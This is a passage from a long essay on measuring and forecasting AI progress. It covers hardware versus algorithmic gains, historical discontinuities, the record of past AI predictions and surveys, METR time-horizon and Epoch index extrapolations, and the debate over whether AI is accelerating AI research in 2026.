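The rate of improvement differed a good deal between domains. Programs for logic puzzles improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, while some planning programs doubled in speed every year. Grace warns that people had drawn attention to those planning programs because the programs had improved so much. For factoring, she couldn't separate the effects of hardware and methods.

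Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, seem to attribute much more of the progress to hardware. They compared results in five fields with the computing power used to produce them.

| Field | Gain that goes with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that tracks computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
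| Temperature forecasts | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The protein result is based on five data points. For oil, Thompson's team looked at four companies but had usable data only for BP, and they first adjusted the data for drilling getting harder over time.

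The middle column shows how much computing power steady improvement requires. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a chess program needs about 14,000 times as much to gain 1,000 points. Steady gains therefore depended on computing power growing exponentially.

The last column is easier to misread. Suppose chess programs gain 20 points a year from faster machines and 20 from better methods, while computing power grows at a steady rate. A graph of ratings against computing power will be a straight line, and computing power will appear to explain all of the improvement, though it produced only half.

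Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results. That shows it helps, but doesn't separate its effect from that of methods that improved at the same time. They also cite evidence against their view, a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that in 1997. Grace's estimate that hardware accounted for about half of the gain in chess is probably nearer the truth than 88 percent, although she calls the evidence very noisy.

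For language models, researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates:

- Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which means halving every six months.
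- Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year from the prices of open models, which means halving every seven and a half months.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined effect grows fifteenfold a year, doubling about every three months. Better methods account for about 40 percent of those doublings. That share is within the range Grace found for older programs, though one of the three estimates is a guess and the other two use different methods.

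### The people doing the research

All these comparisons leave out the number of people working on the problem. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include it. They found that the yearly numbers of publications and patents on AI double about every ten years, although computing power doubles every two. Their explanation is a standard formula from economics:

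output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8.

Here *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers, and *A* stands for everything else. Doubling the computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Five doublings, which take ten years, multiply output by 2. This calculation holds the number of researchers fixed, and output would grow more if that number rose.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent 0.2 from the accounts of American research organisations, where about 80 percent of the value produced goes to employees. The rough fit over five decades is more impressive because they did not choose the exponent to match the data, but they had to assume that pay reflects what people contribute.

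Benchmark results fit less well, since measured performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. One likely reason is that AI has taken a growing share of all computing power. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equalled 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. Counts of papers are also a poor guide to what machines can do, because a minor paper counts as much as one about AlphaGo.

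### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Steady inputs don't guarantee steady results. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for discontinuities, which are jumps in a trend worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It explains the method with an invented case. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, after rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but arrived in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

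When growth is exponential, the calculation uses doublings. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight doubled twice, from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, or once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,500 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' more careful estimate is about 7,000 years.

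*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. They include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, an Egyptian pyramid and an enormous steamship, but none was in computing. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so such events must be rarer in technology as a whole.

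Some jumps come from the way people keep records. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Tests that count only finished work can hide progress in the same way, because a system that gets nine-tenths of the way through every proof scores zero.

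As with chess ratings, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in image recognition. Many researchers nevertheless regard AlexNet as a breakthrough, and the blogger srconstantin (2017) saw a discontinuity there in *Performance Trends in AI*. ImageNet's best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011, then to 15.3 with AlexNet in 2012. The last drop equals more than four years of progress at the previous year's rate, or nearly six if progress means reducing errors by a constant percentage each year. AlexNet therefore came three to five years early, which is a striking jump but below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single year of earlier progress.

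### How sudden was AlphaGo?

Go is a harder case than chess. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and score mainly by surrounding territory. After one move by each side there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess.

In 2006 programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, which judges Go positions without a hand-written evaluation function. The program plays many partly random games from a position to the end and counts the wins. If Black wins 600 of 1,000, the program estimates Black's chances at 60 percent. It then plays more games from the moves that did well. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks much like AlphaZero's, but DeepMind trained AlphaGo's on human games before self-play. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016.

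Just before the match with Lee, the researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the program was less surprising than it looked. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any known rival. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on a competing program that was improving quickly.

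By Brundage's figures, hardware alone took AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200 to well over 3000. Thompson's team found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year, so that jump of roughly 800 points equals almost ten years of progress. AI Impacts counts a jump of about that size as a discontinuity, but most of this one came from DeepMind's willingness to use so many processors at once. Programs running on equal hardware improved much less suddenly.

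Extending the earlier trend also gave nearly the right answer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita used it to predict that programs would pass the best players in four years, and he was off by about a year. But progress then slowed, so the same method applied in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

### Seven kinds of work compared

Few of the tasks in this history have a rating scale as good as those for chess and Go. The dates below for entering the human range mark the first reasonable evidence that a machine had done so, often on a narrow version of the task. Blank cells mean no test settles the question. Only chess and drone racing, where people and machines can compete under the same rules, have dates for passing the best people.

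| Work | First attempt | Entered the human range | Passed the best people | Use in practice | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1948–1951 | about 1957 | about 2006 | by 1984, home chess computers | judging positions without searching every line |
| Flying aircraft | 1914 | 1947, Atlantic crossing | 2025, drone racing only | 1965, touchdown with airline passengers | proving that fatal failures are rare enough |
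| Music | 1956 | 1997, imitating Bach | | 2023–2024, song generators | inventing a style, and testing for it |
| Pictures | by 1966 | by 1966, one simple style | | by 2023, painters' references and sketches | meaning, style and physical materials |
| Prose | 1952 | by 2024, short poems | | 2023, books under human direction | quality over a whole book |
| Mathematical proof | 1956 | 2024, olympiad problems | | 1976, checking cases | explaining proofs and choosing problems |
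| Writing software | 1952 | 2023, tasks of a few minutes | | 1957, compilers | unclear instructions and the cost of checking |

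## Earlier predictions and how they turned out

Once we know roughly when machines reached a level of skill, we can check earlier predictions of when they would. The most useful predictions name a task and a year. Several famous ones do, and most of those were wrong by decades.

### Turing's two numbers

In 1950 Turing expected that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with about a billion bits of storage to play the imitation game well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification".

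The storage forecast was very accurate. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of a new home computer in 2000, although the Cray-2 supercomputer had passed that figure in 1985. The forecast about fooling interrogators took longer to come true. In 2014 a chatbot fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for strange answers. If that result doesn't count, the forecast came true 25 years late, in 2025.

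Turing's estimates of the storage and speed needed were further off than his date. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than a billion bits, and he thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in 2025, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 6,500 times that much storage. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per number, so a machine performing a thousand operations a second would need about 26 years for each token.

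### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions. Within ten years, a digital computer would:

- "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition"
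- "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"
- write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".

The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The chess prediction did not come true until 1997. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 was certainly new, but if it wasn't important enough to count, the theorem prediction did not come true until 2026. The music prediction is harder to judge, because Simon mentioned in the speech that a competent judge already found the Illiac's work "aesthetically interesting". David Cope's imitations of Bach and Chopin, which moved experts in the 1990s, are a fairer test. The psychology prediction still hasn't come true. It relied on Simon's unusual view, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, that a program simulating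 human thought is itself a scientific theory.

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the speech in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He wrote that anyone who wanted honour as a prophet should follow one rule: "Never make negative predictions." Simon still defended the four predictions in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again. He had a point against people who thought machines would never do these things, but a ten-year forecast is no help to anyone who has to plan for something that takes forty years.

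### Bolder claims

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 rather than the commonly cited 1965. He also found that Simon was describing what would be technically possible, and that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. The technical prediction was wrong, but his list of human advantages has proved largely accurate.

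Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec made a narrower forecast, that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain's calculating speed by 2030. He estimated that speed at about 10 trillion calculations a second by scaling up from the retina. A $500 games console reached it in 2020, at least for graphics calculations. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. People still typed most text in 2009, and probably still do.

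| Prediction | Due | Happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a billion bits of storage | about 2000 | 1985 in a supercomputer, about 2000 at home | on time or early |
| Turing: interrogators right at most 70% of the time | about 2000 | 2025 | 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years late |
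| Simon and Newell: music critics value | 1967 | about 1997 | about 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1967 | not yet | at least 59 years late |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1980 | not yet | at least 46 years late |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved | about 1992–1997 | disputed | at least 29 years late |
| Moravec: brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2030 | 2020 | 10 years early |
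| Kurzweil: most text dictated | 2009 | probably not yet | probably at least 17 years late |

The two hardware forecasts did best. Turing and Moravec predicted a quantity that engineers were already improving steadily, while most other forecasters had to guess when somebody would think of a new method.

Armstrong and Sotala similarly argue in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that people are fairly good at predicting results that need only work and money, but bad at predicting insights. They give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something whose date nobody could predict.

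Extending a trend doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, which could at least be measured, and extended the pattern to human thought. He concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### What the sceptics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked artificial intelligence research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In 1965 he pointed out that no program could play even decent amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to the program Mac Hack VI. He also claimed that no kind of program could translate natural language or recognise varied, distorted patterns. His claim about pattern recognition held for photographs until about 2015.

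Dreyfus's main reason was that people don't do these things by following explicit rules, so programmers couldn't write the rules down. He was right about the programs of his day, and the machines that eventually succeeded learned from examples instead. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms were largely correct and impressive in hindsight, and notes that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant a computer programmed by the methods then in use. That defence is fair, but many readers thought he meant any digital computer.

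Shannon had said something similar more cautiously. In a 1961 panel discussion, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes a trained neural network well, except that the network runs as a program on fairly conventional chips. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two, and he was right.

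In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council that funded it. He found that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers had promised, and the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step of a search. This was a real obstacle, and AlphaZero later got around it by learning which few positions were worth examining. Lighthill also called the general-purpose robot a mirage. More than fifty years later, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that robots are still far from working well in homes.

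The least accurate sceptical forecasts were about Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's. Both men knew that Go was too large for the methods that had worked in chess, but they had no way of knowing how soon a different method would arrive.

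### Always about twenty years away

We can't judge forecasters in general from famous cases. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 predictions of when machines would match human abilities, reduced each to a single year, and compared experts with everyone else. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put the event 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

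They also tested the popular theory that forecasters pick a date just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the theory little support.

A more convincing explanation is lack of feedback. Experts improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI twenty years ahead finds out in time to do better. Forecasters can still change their minds, as the statistician I. J. Good did. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, 16 years later than his earlier date.

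### Surveys with named milestones

Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, and repeated the questions with a larger group in 2022. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table uses his dates, except for the two mathematical results, which came later.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Happened |
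|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | about December 2025 |
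| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

In 2023, the 2016 group's forecasts looked excellent. Six milestones had come earlier than its median forecast and six later, as expected from unbiased forecasts. Its record has since worsened, because its forecasts for the mathematical results were wrong by roughly 25 and 40 years, both in the same direction.

The 2022 group's predictions quickly proved inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the group's median prediction, and none came later. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five of them, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things machines had already done, such as winning at poker.

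Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Respondents may choose a number of years that sounds right for a fairly hard problem, whatever the current year is. The median shift between the surveys was three years later, compared with six if respondents had done only that and zero if they had real dates in mind and learned nothing new.

The wording of the question affected forecasts even more. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

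### Forecasting test scores

Forecasters can now check their predictions against benchmark results, which Good could not do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from people with good track records. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13 percent a year later, but it was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Two companies' models reached gold level in July 2025.

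Not every group erred this way. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyzed 64 AI questions from 2021 on the forecasting site Metaculus and found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that 421 people answered around the end of 2024.

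| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

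These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue and the scores on two tests. They overestimated the score on only one test, SWE-bench Verified, and errors in the test may partly explain why. Epoch AI doubted that these errors had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit suggests they may have. The revenue question gave an outdated starting figure, but that would explain only a small part of the underestimate.

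In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. If Naam's figure of about four hours for that model is right, a system that already existed had exceeded both forecasts for December. The institute has since concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

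### Laundry and radiology

Forecasts about physical work have tended to be too optimistic. Moravec noted in 1988 that it was easier to give a computer an adult's score on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry some thirty years before they succeeded at the Putnam competition, but success at the Putnam came first. Physical skills don't always come late, though. Drones have beaten champion pilots, although a race course is much more orderly than a basket of laundry.

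Enthusiasts have also underestimated how much of a job tests don't measure. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places in radiology.

Everyday use is a harder case, because the 2025 forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third of the 421 forecasters, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern. Revenue measures what people will pay for, and it can grow quickly while most jobs change little.

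### Which predictions people remember

People quote predictions that failed spectacularly, so the early enthusiasts probably look more typical of their field than they were. The most extreme quotation may not be real. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald".

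Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, according to Muehlhauser. He also warns that the collection of forecasts behind statistics like Armstrong and Sotala's is not very diverse. About 70 percent of its 65 individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

Surveys are less open to this problem. One in 1972 asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years and 32 percent said in 20 to 50. The largest group, 42 percent, expected it to take more than 50 years, which still looked right in 2022.

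## What machines may accomplish next

Forecasters in 2026 have much better measurements than the computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey, but their dates for human-level AI still differ by decades. Some extend a past trend, while others compare computers with brains, collect opinions, or model what happens when AI speeds up AI research. They also define human-level AI differently, which explains some of the disagreement.

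### Extending the time horizon

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue. In METR's results of November 2026, the best models succeeded 50 percent of the time at tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 4.2 times as long, or 2.06 doublings. Models will reach that length in a little over eight months if the task length doubles every four months, or in more than fourteen months if it doubles every seven.

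| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | November 2029 | February 2032 |

The gap between the two dates grows by three months with every doubling, from about half a year in the first row to more than two years in the last. Faisal gives the latest measured doubling time as 3.6 months, which favours the earlier dates.

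The starting value matters even more. On the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to agents, the 50 percent horizon was only about two hours in autumn 2026. Reaching a working month from there takes 6.4 doublings, which would happen by late 2028 at the faster rate and by mid-2030 at the slower one.

Even short extrapolations can go wrong. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the pace had increased, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at the top of her range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

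Multiples can also make a forecast sound more dramatic than it is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the seven-month doubling to 2030 and projects models 200 times as capable as GPT-5. Capability here means the length of task that a model completes with 80 percent success. METR first put that at 25 minutes for GPT-5, so the forecast is for tasks of about two working weeks.

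### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon is measured mostly on software tasks. The broadest current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score, much as the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game. The index can therefore compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. If one model scores 90 percent on an old benchmark and 20 percent on a new one, and another is tested only on the new one and scores 50 percent, the second gets the higher rating.

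The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the rise since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Naam describes a rule of thumb for interpreting this scale, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule is based on models that METR had tested. The index also relies on tests that are easy to score, so it is a poor guide to how well machines write novels or do housework.

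### Comparing computers with the brain

Before language models could do much, forecasters had no useful trend in machine ability that they could project forward. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra instead asked how much computation it might take to train a machine as capable as a person, and when developers could afford it.

One of Cotra's comparisons used a human lifetime. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, with a range from 10^13 to 10^17. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so the total is about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10^41 operations.

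Those numbers differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power, grows about tenfold a year. That figure is the product, rounded down, of yearly growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. At that rate, basing the forecast on evolution rather than a lifetime would make the forecast date 17 years later.

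Cotra weighed six such comparisons and estimated a median date of about 2050 for AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. In 2022 she moved the date to 2040, partly because she had come to think training on short tasks might be enough. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM that year, more than the lifetime estimate, but the model could not do an adult's job. A machine may need far more practice than a child, or may learn the wrong things from that practice. The comparison was reasonable when little else was available, but direct tests of models now provide better evidence.

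### Surveys and forecasting sites

Surveys do not require choosing a single model of progress, but the dates they produce depend heavily on the question. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, though exact definitions vary a good deal.

O'Neill and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones, by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the same survey, the median estimate for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116.

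The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about the first "general AI system". To qualify, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It would also have to pass other tests, including one in robotics (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
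|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | AI has an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| Researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines outperform people at every task |
| Researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Machines can take over every occupation |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | 2032 | One system passes a long Turing test and several other tests |

In 2020, the Metaculus date was 2062. By February 2025 it was mid-2030, but by April 2026 it had moved later, to 2032, even though models had improved quickly in the meantime. The robotics requirement may be one reason, since better coding doesn't help much with assembling a model car. None of these dates is a forecast for the everyday use of AI, which could come earlier or later.

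### When AI speeds up AI research

The earliest predicted dates come from models in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI sooner. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents at a leading company take over coding and then most of the research, and progress becomes far too fast for people to follow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows by 4 percent a year, 500 times that rate would multiply AI labour about 21-fold annually. AI labour equal to 1 percent of the human total would then overtake it in about a year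 and a half.

The growth figures are easier to defend than the rest of this argument. If 20 assistants can all do the same half of a researcher's job, the researcher still has to do the other half. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit that pattern.

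Whether feedback keeps accelerating progress also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months, and better AI makes each further step of the same size take 20 percent less time than the one before. The steps take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them would take only 12/(1 – 0.8), or 60 months in total. But if each step also requires 25 percent more work than the last, every step takes 12 months, since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. If each requires 30 percent more, progress slows despite the growing help from AI.

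Infinite progress in five years is impossible. Genewein's team notes that in real systems, growth like this runs into limits and bends into an S-shape. Nobody knows how far AI research would get before reaching those limits. AI Impacts argues that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes strong enough to dominate, so anyone who expects an exception needs a specific reason. It said the case for an exception would be stronger if measurements of the relationships involved pointed to very fast growth.

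### Has the acceleration begun?

On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

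In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He considers METR's estimate several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from other data. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Both men could be right, because AI can speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones.

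Naam also argues that Anthropic progressed faster partly because it was catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster progress. Mowshowitz replies that companies' best models are unreleased, so public scores miss the latest gains. He concedes that the public scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

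OpenAI's internal index is a useful check because the company was already at the frontier. Its rate of 16.4 points a year is 17 percent above Epoch AI's 14, which is some acceleration but far less than a doubling.

A rough calculation also suggests caution about the Anthropic figure. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and the index rises by the same amount each time their product doubles. To double the index's pace without faster growth in compute, efficiency would have to improve about 45-fold a year, while published estimates are mostly between threefold and sixfold. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index. METR itself warned that the index could exaggerate progress because its tasks are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

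### What OpenAI's researchers say about agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from 0.5. But staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Some specialists in the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

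OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. Suppose output is *K*^*a* × *L*^(1–*a*), where *K* is computing power and *L* is the number of people, and either sacrifice would reduce output as much as losing the agents. Then 0.7^*a* = 0.6^(1–*a*), so *a* is about 0.59, and each of these losses would reduce output by about 19 percent. Having the agents would therefore raise output by about 23 percent. This is weak evidence because the staff were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but it is another estimate well below a doubling.

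### Why growth might slow

Ge and colleagues offer the most explicit model of a slowdown. Their simple S-curve implied a ceiling that new models soon appeared to pass, but they also fitted a second model with two parts:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + *c* × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from larger models and more data, and reasoning ability comes from training models to work through problems. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constant *c* sets how much reasoning helps. Because the parts are multiplied together, a new method can keep the total growing almost exponentially after an older one has levelled off. The fitted curves have their turning points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

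Ge's team reported that S-curves fitted METR's data more closely than an exponential did. But they scored the fits by absolute errors, so missing a two-hour horizon by 10 percent counted far more than missing a ten-second horizon by half. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge's team acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair.

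The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until July 2026 and then diverged, so later results are a better test. METR's November results favour the exponential, although most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Ge and colleagues could reply that another method has arrived, but then their model can't predict when growth will stop.

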